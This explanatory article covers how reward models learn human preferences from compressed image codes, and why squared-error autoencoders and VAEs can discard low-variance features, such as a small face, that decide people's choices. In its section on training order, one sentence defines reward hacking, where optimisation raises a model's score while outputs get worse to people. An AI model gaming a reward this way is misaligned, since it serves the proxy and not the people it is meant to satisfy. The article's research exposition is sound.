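# Why reconstruction-trained representations can discard features that drive human preference judgements

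## Learning what people prefer from a compressed copy of an image

A reward model is a function, fitted to human comparisons, that scores a machine's outputs, such as images, videos or a few seconds of a robot's behaviour. A higher score should mean that people like the output better. Engineers use the scores to choose among a generator's images and to train the generator. Many reward models work from a compressed copy of the image instead of its pixels. The network that makes the copy has usually learned to reproduce images as exactly as it can, with no information about what people like, so the copy can lack a detail that decides which of two images people choose.

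Two pictures of a street might be identical except for one passer-by's face, which is intact in the first and smeared in the second. The face is 16 pixels across in a picture 512 pixels across, so it covers about a thousandth of the area, yet almost anyone would choose the first picture. The condition of the face is a preference-relevant feature, meaning a property of an output that changes which of two outputs people choose. A reward model that learns from compressed copies can learn this preference only if compression preserves some trace of the difference.

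### From choices to scores

A reward model should recover utility, the value a person actually places on an output, but nobody can measure utility directly. People could score outputs out of five, but they use such scales differently, so one person's 4 can be another's 3. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between pairs of short clips. They chose this method mainly because they found people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

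That was an impression from running the experiments. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had the same 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers gave both methods the same number of judgements.

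Comparisons rank outputs but don't show how good any of them is, so Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings to place their ranking on a scale from 1 to 5. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) points out that a comparison also gives no direct insight into which aspect of an image drove the choice. In the street pair the reason is clear because the images differ in only one way. Two ordinary images made from the same prompt differ in composition, colour and many details, and the dataset records only which one won. A reward model can still learn from many such choices that faces matter, because intact faces will win somewhat more often than smeared ones, but only if its input retains the faces.

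The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The model assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people will choose A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when A's score is 1 higher and 88 percent when it is 2 higher, and it approaches 100 percent as the gap widens. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

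Fitting the model means adjusting r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises the negative log-likelihood, where the sum runs over all the comparisons:

loss = − Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. Each person who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and each person who picks B adds 1.31. Training widens the gap if nearly everyone picks A and narrows it if more than 27 percent pick B.

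*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and loss as the standard for text-to-image systems, where r takes the prompt as well as the picture. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. They did this because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, while the plain formula makes mistakes vanishingly rare once one output is far better than the other.

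### Why designers compress first

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. A choice between two pictures carries at most about one bit of information. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, say this kind of feedback yields "a few hundred bits per hour" from each person. With so many inputs and so few choices, a flexible function can overfit, meaning it fits every recorded choice through accidents of those particular pictures and then fails on new ones. Ibarz and colleagues had a few thousand pairs of clips, and they added noise to the input and penalties on the network to reduce overfitting.

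Another defence is to compress the input, and the standard tool for this is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an input into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder uses the code to produce a copy of the input. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which measures how much the copy differs from the input, usually as squared pixel error. This requires no labels, so designers can train an autoencoder on as many images as they can find.

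A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose code is noisy and whose training penalises the amount of information in the code. The penalty tends to produce a smoother code, in which a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the picture. Some encoders, such as contrastive ones, have no decoder and are not trained to reproduce pixels. A contrastive encoder learns to give similar codes to matching items, such as two views of an image or an image and its caption, and different codes to other items.

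Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, show that compression can make a small set of comparisons enough to learn a useful reward. For each of five Atari games, they had 12 recorded demonstrations, which make 66 pairs. They reduced each game state to 64 numbers, fixed that reduction, and made the reward a weighted sum of those numbers, so they had only 64 weights left to fit. They then trained players on the resulting rewards, and in all five games the players' average score beat the best demonstration. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the trained player averaged about 390.

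Compression also helps when a person guides a search. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) started with software that draws a wheel spoke from nine settings. An autoencoder condensed pictures of spokes into a description of their shape, and a VAE then reduced the description and the nine settings to five numbers in total. An optimiser searched the space of those five numbers based on people's choices. The team used a VAE because its code is smooth, so a small movement of a slider makes a small change to the design.

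In their study with 40 participants, the five-number space led to wheels closer to the target shape than the original nine settings did, and more of the suggestions were feasible designs. Part of the improvement came from screening the designs before training the VAE. The researchers removed unworkable wheels, which cut 2,450,000 combinations of settings to 30,502. In simulation, compressing to five numbers without this screening made both results worse.

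Human comparisons of images are no longer so scarce. The ImageRewardDB dataset has about 130,000 pairs, and HPDv3 has 1.17 million, according to *PosterReward* (2026). In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained on around 5 million votes covering more than 100 image generators. If preventing overfitting were the only reason to compress images, designers with that much data might skip the compression step.

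Many reward models still read the compressed code because image generators already work on such codes. A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In many recent systems it does this on the latent code of a VAE, and the decoder runs only once, at the end. A reward model that reads codes can skip the decoder. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) timed one such model at 54 milliseconds per image when it scored the code directly and 154 milliseconds when it started from pixels.

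The saving in computation is larger for video. In *Through the PRISM*, Wu, Po and colleagues (2026) scored videos while they were still half noise and dropped the weak candidates. Generating several candidates and keeping the best then took as little as a tenth of the computation.

### Where information can vanish

The order of training matters more than any single component. Designers first train the encoder on images without human labels, then usually freeze it so that later training doesn't change how it turns an image into a code. Next they collect comparisons, pass every image through the encoder, and fit the reward model to the codes. Last, they optimise against the reward model's scores. They may generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to adjust a generator or a policy (the rule by which a robot or game player picks its actions)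 until its outputs score higher. If this optimisation goes far enough, it can lead to reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while people judge the outputs to be getting worse.

The score for an image x is r(x) = R(E(x)), where E is the encoder and R is the part fitted to the comparisons. *SIRL* (2023), a method for learning robot rewards, uses a composite of this form in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the encoder gives the two street pictures the same code. R must then give them the same score, so the predicted preference is 50 percent. More people choosing the intact face would not change that prediction, because E discarded the difference before anyone expressed a preference.

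Identical codes are an extreme case. More often the codes differ slightly, and the size of the difference depends largely on how much ignoring the face would have increased the encoder's pixel error during training.

Papers in this area often treat the compression as perfect. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, defines the code as Enc(x) and then sets x equal to the decoded code. For most images this equality is only approximate, because a VAE's copy is close to the original but seldom identical. It is exact for an image taken directly from a generator that uses the same VAE, because the decoder computed every pixel from the code, so the code already contains everything in the picture. But preference datasets pool images from many generators, and HPDv3 also includes real images, so an encoder has to compress many of them from their pixels.

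Brown and colleagues departed from the four steps by using human judgement to learn their 64 numbers. They trained the encoder on a VAE loss, three other label-free tasks (such as predicting which action came between two game states), and a loss on the ranked demonstrations. This combination worked better than either the label-free tasks or the rankings alone. The result supports compressing before fitting the reward, but it is weaker evidence for compressing without any labels.

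### Three ways to connect the comparisons to the pixels

Reward models differ in how much of the computation from pixels to score is trained on preference comparisons. Most contain a backbone, a pretrained network whose features are used to compute the score. The backbone may be a contrastive encoder, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) or a repurposed image generator.

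In the most restricted arrangement, everything except a small final network stays frozen. Wu and colleagues pass each video through a frozen VAE encoder and then through the first layers of a frozen video generator. They use human comparisons to train only the final network, which has 21.8 million parameters and turns the generator's features into a score. This training takes little compute and leaves the generator's features intact. The comparisons can teach the model how to weigh the information in the code, but they cannot restore what the encoder discarded.

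Designers can instead fine-tune the backbone, letting the comparisons adjust its internal weights too. Yang and colleagues tried both versions on the same 8-billion-parameter image generator. The reward model picked the human favourite in 72.3 percent of HPDv3 test pairs with the backbone frozen and 77.6 percent with fine-tuning. On the ImageReward test the gain was larger, from 57.5 to 67.0 percent. The VAE stayed frozen in both versions, so fine-tuning changed how the backbone used the code but not the code itself. "Fine-tuned" can describe two different systems, because a fine-tuned vision-language model typically starts from the image's pixels, while this reward model starts from a VAE's code.

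Fine-tuning can also make a reward model lose features that people care about. Su and colleagues looked at HPSv3, a reward model fine-tuned from a vision-language model on preference pairs. It predicted human choices about 10 percentage points better than the original model. But on Winoground, a test of matching images to captions that describe the same things in different arrangements, it fell from 83.4 to 66.9 percent, where guessing gives 50.

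The remaining arrangement trains the whole reward model from raw pixels, with no pretrained encoder. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari. Their network took four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, 28,224 numbers in all, and for each game it learned from 5,500 human comparisons, which took roughly five hours of one person's time. The comparisons shaped every layer, so no earlier training objective determined which features were kept, although the frames had already been shrunk from 210 by 160 pixels. But the network had to learn both visual features and human preferences from the comparisons. That was feasible for small pictures of simple games, where most of the game-playing agents improved substantially, though with human feedback the Qbert agent never got past the first level. A 512-by-512 colour picture has about 28 times as many numbers, and its contents vary far more.

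## How squared error decides which features an autoencoder keeps

The usual reconstruction loss averages squared pixel errors over the whole picture, so a pixel in a face counts as much as a pixel in the sky. A feature's effect on the loss therefore depends on how many pixels it covers and how far off those pixels are.

### What a smeared face costs

If the face in the street picture is slightly larger, at 24 pixels across, it covers 576 of the 262,144 pixels, or 0.22 percent. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the decoder smears the face with a squared error of 0.02 per pixel, a typical pixel in the face is off by about 14 percent of the full range. The smear adds 0.0022 × 0.02 = 0.000044 to the mean loss.

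Now suppose the decoder draws the face perfectly but makes half the picture 1 percent too bright, which hardly anyone would notice. The squared error is 0.01² = 0.0001 for each affected pixel, which adds 0.00005 to the loss, slightly more than the ruined face adds. Doubling the brightness error to 2 percent would quadruple that amount to 0.0002.

An autoencoder with a long enough code could reconstruct both accurately. If the code is too short, discarding the face gives the lower loss.

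### The linear case

A linear autoencoder is a poor tool for real images, but its mathematics is simple enough to show exactly what it keeps. Each number in its code is a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel of the copy is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. Think of every image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and subtract the average image so that the cloud of points centres on zero. If the code has K numbers, all the copies lie in one flat K-dimensional slice through this space. The best copy of an image is the nearest point in the slice. The error is then at right angles to the copy, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

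‖image‖² = ‖copy‖² + ‖image − copy‖²

Averaging this equation over the dataset turns the left side into the total pixel variance, which no autoencoder can change, and the last term into the reconstruction loss, summed rather than averaged over pixels. The loss is therefore smallest for the slice that contains the most variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that slice. It takes the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. Write v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on for the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest. A slice can contain each direction wholly, partly or not at all, and the shares always add up to K. The slice captures the most variance when it contains the K strongest directions whole. The loss is whatever it leaves out:

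loss = v₍K+1₎ + v₍K+2₎ + …

Dropping a direction costs exactly its variance, and nothing else about the direction matters.

Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, trace this result to Eckart and Young in 1936. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that a plain linear autoencoder finds the right subspace, but its code can be any reversible mixture of the principal directions. This mixing does not harm a reward model, which can learn weights that undo it.

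### Variance and utility rank features differently

Suppose a set of pictures varies only in overall brightness, colour balance and the condition of a face, and that each of these is a principal direction. Suppose also that utility is a weighted sum of the three. Because principal directions are uncorrelated, each one contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of utility.

| Direction | Pixel variance | Utility weight | Contribution to utility variance |
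|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Colour balance | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Face | 0.1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Total | 10.1 | | 1.08 |

An autoencoder with a two-number code keeps brightness and colour balance. This retains 99 percent of the pixel variance but only 17 percent of the utility variance. Keeping brightness and the face instead would retain 90 percent of the pixel variance and 92 percent of the utility variance. Brightness and colour balance are uncorrelated with the face's condition, so a linear reward model can't predict it from them.

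In general, reconstruction ranks directions by variance, v, while preference ranks them by squared weight times variance, w²v. Low variance therefore does not by itself make a feature matter to people, and the two rankings would agree if every weight were the same. A low-variance direction matters more to people than a high-variance one only if the ratio of their weights exceeds the square root of the ratio of their variances. Brightness has 90 times the variance of the face, so the face needs a weight at least 9.5 times as large, and in the example its weight is 30 times as large.

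Statisticians had this argument about regression long before image autoencoders existed. They often reduce predictors to their leading principal components before fitting a regression, and *Fisher Lecture* (Cook, 2007) recounts the dispute over whether this is safe. David Cox objected in 1968 that the outcome might depend on the least important component, and that there was no logical reason why it could not. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey replied in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such an outcome, but that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Later authors found real regressions in which trailing components carried important information.

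Mosteller and Tukey seem to have been right about the usual case. *On principal components and regression* notes that outcomes are often observed to correlate strongly with the leading components, and offers a probabilistic explanation. In a simple version of that argument applied to the example, the weights for brightness and the face are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and brightness contributes more to utility 93 percent of the time. The face can regularly contribute more only if people's weights are systematically larger on features that cause little pixel variance.

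There is some reason to expect this with preference data, because people usually compare two images made from the same prompt. The pixel variance of a whole dataset includes the differences between streets, beaches and kitchens, but two pictures of a street have few of those differences. Much of the variance that an encoder preserves therefore can't decide the comparison, while smaller differences may. How often they do depends on the people judging, so it can't be derived from a theory of autoencoders.

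### Testing the idea on object recognition

The main modern source for the argument is Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They asked why autoencoders make convincing copies of images while their codes do relatively badly at recognising what the images show. Their theory starts with one linear encoder that serves two purposes. A decoder reconstructs the image from the code, and a separate predictor uses the same code to guess a label:

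loss = ‖prediction − label‖² + λ ‖copy − image‖²

The number λ sets how much reconstruction counts. As λ falls to 0, the best solution becomes ordinary least squares, the standard way to predict labels from pixels. As λ grows without limit, it becomes PCA. Balestriero and LeCun derived an exact formula for the best encoder between these limits, and this encoder changes continuously with λ. It stays the same for every λ, so that reconstruction and recognition need the same code, only when the K strongest directions of the images span the same space as the K strongest directions of the labels. They report that real data never satisfies this condition.

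They therefore defined a graded measure of alignment:

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

For class labels, YᵀY is a table that records whether each pair of images shares a class. P contains all the principal directions of the images, and Pₖ contains only the k strongest. The measure is the share of this table that the k strongest directions can account for. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with k, and anyone with labels can compute it without training an autoencoder.

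Results varied widely across the seven datasets. For images without backgrounds, such as digits, alignment was already high with a code a fifth the size of the input. It was lower for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in 10 classes, and lower again for CIFAR-100, which has similar photos but 100 classes. For TinyImagenet, whose photos are larger and more varied, alignment rose only in proportion to k, as it would be expected to if directions were picked at random. Pixel variance was therefore no guide to which directions help recognition in TinyImagenet. That is a problem for a short code, but a milder one than in the face example, where variance favoured the wrong directions.

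Balestriero and LeCun then removed directions from the TinyImagenet photos themselves and trained an image classifier on the results. The classifier reached 45 percent accuracy on photos that kept only the strongest directions, covering 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent on photos that kept only the weakest, covering 20 percent. The two sets overlap, so their shares of the variance add up to more than 100 percent. Photos rebuilt from the strongest directions keep only coarse patterns of light and colour, while the weakest directions preserve finer structure that makes objects easier to recognise.

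This result is striking, but it doesn't show that a weak direction is worth more than a strong one when each takes up one number in a code of limited size. The variances of natural images fall off very steeply, so there are far more weak directions than strong ones. The strongest directions also clearly contain plenty of information about objects, given that guessing among TinyImagenet's 200 classes would score 0.5 percent.

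The study's labels were also object classes, not people's choices between two images. Some things people like in a picture, such as its lighting, colours and overall composition, probably show up in the strongest directions, so an autoencoder's features would work well for a reward model judging those qualities. The argument about faces and small text needs separate evidence.

Balestriero and LeCun proved that the linear theory also holds for a sufficiently powerful nonlinear encoder as long as the decoder is linear. With a nonlinear decoder, the proof covers only the start of training. Image autoencoders have deep, nonlinear decoders, so for most of their training the theory is only a guide. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) still gives reason to expect the same tendency. It argues that pixel error makes a VAE use most of its code's limited information capacity for a few high-variance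 directions.

### Weak directions arrive late

Even an autoencoder with room for every principal direction of the data doesn't learn them all at once. Balestriero and LeCun measured the error along each direction as several deep autoencoders trained. The error along the strongest directions fell first. The weak directions, which were more useful for recognition, improved exponentially more slowly.

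Refinetti and Goldt show how this happens in a simpler network, a nonlinear autoencoder with one hidden layer. In their equations, the encoder learns each direction at a speed scaled by that direction's variance. In their simulations, the reconstruction error stayed level, dropped suddenly, then levelled off again. Each level matched the error of PCA with a certain number of components, so each drop marked the point where the network learned another component. The equations also accurately predicted training on CIFAR-10 photos.

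The copies start to look good well before this process ends. Balestriero and LeCun point out that recognition keeps improving long after the copies look good. Someone who stops training when the copies look good or the loss curve looks flat may therefore end up with a network that hasn't learned the details a reward model will need.

### Equal copies from unequal codes

If a feature barely affects the reconstruction loss, the loss is a poor way to check whether the code contains it. Balestriero and LeCun demonstrated this with pairs of autoencoders trained on Imagenette, a set of photos from ten ImageNet classes. The two networks in a pair had the same design and training settings, but one was trained only to reconstruct, while the other's encoder was also trained to help a classifier attached to its code.

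Both networks reached the same reconstruction error on the training photos and on new ones. Yet for a given error, accuracy on new photos ranged from 50 percent to almost 90 percent. The gap remained with a nonlinear probe, so the plain autoencoder wasn't just storing the same information in a form that a linear probe would miss.

Training with labels made the network better at predicting labels, as expected, without making its copies worse. Two autoencoders with equal pixel error could differ just as much in how well their codes preserve faces, and a designer who compared only the errors could not tell which code preserved them better.

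A larger code eases the problem. Once it has room for both the strong and the weak directions, the same network can reconstruct well and keep the useful details, and Balestriero and LeCun expect it to do so by the end of training. But they add that higher-resolution images and more complex backgrounds require a larger code, because both add strong directions that take up space.

### Damaging the input

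Designers can also change the training task. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and learns to produce the original. Only some kinds of damage change which directions the code keeps.

The best-known version is the masked autoencoder, which *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) introduced. The training program divides an image into square patches and removes a random selection, typically 75 percent. The encoder processes only the remaining patches. The decoder receives their codes, along with a placeholder for each gap, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss counts errors only in the missing patches. With so much of the image missing, the network can rarely fill a gap by extending the neighbouring patches, so it does better if its code captures something about the objects in the scene.

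Masking helps a lot on ordinary photos. Balestriero and LeCun cite a rise in ImageNet accuracy from about 50 to 74 percent for masked autoencoders. They also extended their exact formula to damaged inputs to calculate how masking affects alignment. Masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor, especially for short codes, but on a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already good, every mask larger than a single pixel made it worse. The best mask size differed between datasets, so it is hard to choose one before knowing what the code will be used for.

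Adding Gaussian noise, the random speckle of a bad photograph, does nothing for a linear autoencoder. Noise of variance s in every pixel changes the score by which training ranks a direction from v to

v² / (v + s)

This score still rises with v, so the ranking stays the same. With s = 1, the variances of 9, 1 and 0.1 in the earlier example give scores of 8.1, 0.5 and 0.009, and a two-number code would still drop the face. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the result holds for any amount of noise and any label.

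The proof about Gaussian noise is sound, but it concerns linear networks and doesn't show that noise is useless in general. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes a deep autoencoder that learns competitive features by removing additive noise. It projects each image patch onto principal components, adds noise in that space, and converts the result back to pixels.

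Noise aimed at particular directions can change the ranking even in the linear case. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out how much of it training needs. They divided the directions in the data into important and irrelevant ones, and let the training program add random variation along the irrelevant ones, at α² times their natural variance. If this is the only alteration and data is unlimited, their condition for a reconstruction-trained encoder to keep just the important directions becomes

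α² > g/s − 1

where g is the largest irrelevant variance and s the smallest important one. When the irrelevant variation is weaker than everything important, any α will do. Now treat brightness as irrelevant and the face as important, with variances of 9 and 0.1. The program would have to vary brightness at random with 89 times its natural variance before the encoder preferred the face.

Van Assel and colleagues also solved the problem for joint-embedding methods, such as contrastive encoders, which match altered versions of the same image. Under the same simplification, the alterations only need to vary the irrelevant features by some amount, however small. They conclude that reconstruction generally suits data whose irrelevant features are weak, and joint-embedding suits data where they are strong. With either method, more unlabelled images don't make up for poorly chosen alterations. A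 model trained on labels can learn from enough examples to ignore brightness, but an encoder trained without labels gets no evidence that brightness is irrelevant.

Van Assel and colleagues found a similar result in deep networks when they tested encoders on photos damaged by pixelation, noise and blur. From the mildest damage to the worst, the masked autoencoder lost 25.1 percent of its accuracy, compared with 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding encoders. This favours joint-embedding for recognising objects. The implication for reward models is less clear, because blur, which is irrelevant to naming a dog, matters when choosing the better photo of it.

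### When the strong directions are the useful ones

Since 2024, the best evidence in favour of learning from pixels has come from tasks that depend on detail or layout. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Pixio, an improved masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion web images, with DINOv3, a leading encoder that learns without reconstructing pixels. Pixio was better at estimating distances in indoor photos, with an error of 0.268 against 0.320, and it scored 78.4 against 75.3 on a set of robot tasks. The two were about equally good at outlining objects. Pixio did worse than DINOv3 when a linear classifier was used to identify the objects in ImageNet photos.

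Much of Pixio's improvement over older masked autoencoders came from changes other than to the pixel loss. The original design had a small decoder, and Pixio's team suspected that the encoder's last layers were doing part of the decoding. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised accuracy on one ImageNet test from 35.3 to 55.8 percent. Hiding groups of neighbouring patches instead of scattered single ones also helped, because a network can often fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbours.

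An encoder trained on pixel error can therefore learn useful features. But Pixio provides little evidence about short codes. Its main encoder produces 1,280 numbers for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which has only 768 pixel values. Because the code is larger than the picture, it doesn't force a choice between brightness and the face, as a compressed code does.

*Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) is the most direct challenge to Balestriero and LeCun. It repeats the experiment of removing directions, using images of single lines of handwriting from six collections in five languages, and finds the reverse. A text reader trained on the strongest directions did nearly as well as one trained on the full images, while a reader trained on the weakest directions failed almost completely, even when those directions contained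 the same total variance. A line of handwriting is nearly all ink and blank paper, so the strokes that distinguish the letters are also what varies most from image to image.

In a test on handwriting, encoders trained to reconstruct pixels did best, as the variance argument predicts. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza trained six encoders of the same size on the same handwriting, froze them, and trained a small reader on each. The reader got 5.5 percent of characters wrong on average with the masked autoencoder, 10.6 percent with the best encoder trained without pixel reconstruction, and 14.5 and 19.2 percent with the two contrastive encoders. The masked autoencoder also needed fewer labels. With a tenth of them, its error rate was 8.8 percent, still below the 10.6 percent that the best encoder trained without pixel reconstruction reached with all of them. That would be valuable in a reward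 model with few comparisons to learn from.

The study used only Latin scripts and one training run per experiment, but the gaps are large and the masked autoencoder came first on all six collections. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza expect the same pattern for text in photographs, which they did not test. It may well hold for a close crop of a sign, where the letters fill the picture, but in a full street scene the lettering over a shop door might cover no more pixels than a passer-by's face.

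## How the limited capacity of a variational autoencoder removes weak features

A plain autoencoder drops features when its code has too few dimensions, but a VAE's information penalty can remove a feature even when the code has unused dimensions.

### A price on information

For each image, a VAE's encoder produces a mean μ and a noise level σ for every number in the code. The program then draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder works from the draw. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced this design. The training loss has two terms, and a later variant, the β-VAE, puts an adjustable weight β on the second:

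loss = ‖image − copy‖² / 2n + β × KL

The first term is the squared pixel error, averaged over the random draws. The number n is the decoder's noise variance, which is the expected squared error per pixel under the model. A larger n gives pixel errors less weight.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how far the bell curve for this image is from a fixed one, called the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number in the code contributes

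KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every image, the number is pure noise. The number carries information only if its mean changes from image to image and the noise is small enough for the change to show. Moving the mean away from 0 and shrinking the noise both raise the KL. For example, a mean of 1 with a noise level of 0.1 gives a KL of 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits).

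*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) proves that the average KL is at least the amount of information the code carries about the image. Because the loss multiplies the KL by β, storing one more nat about a face lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than β.

### Features below the water level

Suppose the pixels vary along principal directions, as in PCA, and that each direction follows a bell curve. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, shows that R nats can't describe a direction of variance v with a mean squared error below v·e^(−2R). The direction therefore adds at least this much to the loss:

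v·e^(−2R) / 2n + βR

Starting from R = 0, a little information reduces the first part at a rate of v/n and adds to the second at a rate of β. It is worth storing only if v is greater than βn. If so, the best choice is to keep adding information until the remaining error is exactly βn. Writing D for βn, the direction gets this many bits:

R = max(0, ½ log₂(v / D))

A linear VAE can reach this optimum. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) proved that for β = 1 the best linear VAE matches probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that treats whatever the code leaves out as noise. Its decoder scales a principal direction with variance v by √(v − n), or by zero if v is below n. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) extended the result to any β and found a threshold of βn. Researchers call this loss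 of directions posterior collapse, where the posterior is the distribution of the code given an image.

In compression theory the formula is known as reverse water-filling, and *Rate-Distortion Auto-Encoders* (2013) connects it to PCA. A component whose variance is above the water level D gets bits according to its variance, and a component below that level gets none.

In the earlier example, brightness, colour balance and the face had variances of 9, 1 and 0.1, and the face accounted for 83 percent of the variance in utility. The table shows what a noisy code keeps at four water levels.

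| Water level | Brightness | Colour balance | Face | Pixel variance kept | Utility variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits | 1.7 bits | 99.7% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3.7 bits | 2.2 bits | 0.5 bits | 98.5% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 bits | 1.7 bits | 0 bits | 97.0% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 bits | 1.2 bits | 0 bits | 95.0% | 15% |

At a water level of 0.2, the best code leaves an error of 0.2 in brightness and 0.2 in colour balance. It drops the face, which adds an error of only 0.1. A longer code would not recover the face, because every number after the second would be pure noise. Recovering it would require a lower β or n.

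The encoder uses fewer bits for the face as the water level rises. Using a few bits is still very different from using none, because designers can leave out the noise after training and give the reward model the means. At a water level of 0.05, the mean still varies with the condition of the face, so a linear reward model could recover that condition in full by giving the mean a larger weight. At 0.1 and above, the mean is the same for every image, so no weight can recover any information about the face.

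Wang and Ziyin point out that a high β also shrinks the directions that survive, whereas a code that is too short removes directions without shrinking the rest. They add that losing some directions may be desirable because it can filter out noise, which applies if the weak directions contain camera grain but not if they contain the face.

### Features enter a deep network's code in order

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, found that a model encoded features one after another as they raised its information budget from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. The images showed a white shape on a black background, varying in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave the model the true value of each property, so it didn't have to learn to extract them from the images, and it learned how precisely to pass each one to the decoder.

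At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only where the shape was. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong. If people cared only about the kind of shape, a code limited to 7.3 nats would be useless for predicting their choices, even though it captured position and size.

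Lucas and colleagues tested the threshold on deep VAEs trained to encode each image of a handwritten digit as 200 numbers. They counted a number as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 percent of images. With the decoder's noise variance fixed at 10, 90 percent of the numbers collapsed. At a variance of 1, a common default in public implementations, 27 percent collapsed, and at 0.01 none did. The trend was less regular for photos of celebrities' faces, where 81 percent collapsed at a variance of 10, 3 percent at 1, 33 percent at 0.1 and none at 0.01.

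Based on the linear theory, Lucas and colleagues recommend letting the network learn n during training, but this didn't fully solve the problem in their deep networks. On the digits, runs that started with n at 10 and at 0.001 ended with similar values, 1.3 and 1.2, but 74 percent of the numbers collapsed in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Wang and Ziyin proved that a linear VAE with a learned n can still collapse completely on some datasets unless β is below 1.

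*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion for total collapse that doesn't assume linear networks. With β = 1, the whole code becomes uninformative when n exceeds the variance of the strongest direction in the data. The paper's experiments with nonlinear networks agreed with this on synthetic data and small photos. The criterion doesn't identify which features disappear before that point, so the evidence for the order in which a deep network loses them still comes from the linear theory and experiments like Burgess's.

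### Why a lost face looks blurred or generic

When the code doesn't determine a detail, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that could have produced the code, weighted by how likely each one is given the code. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) attributes the blurriness of VAE images to this averaging.

Suppose a pixel at the edge of an eye is black (0) in half the images that share a code and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder always draws black, or always draws white, the squared error is 1 for half the images and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.5. If it draws mid-grey, the error is 0.25 for every image, so training pushes the decoder towards grey.

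The decoder's output depends on what it averages. If the code preserves the position and angle of a head but not the facial features, the average is a smooth, generic face. If the code also loses the position, the average is a blur. In the street example, both pictures would have the same partly smeared face.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some VAEs trained with β = 4 didn't encode a cube's rotation and reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. A cube averaged over all its rotations looks rather like a cylinder.

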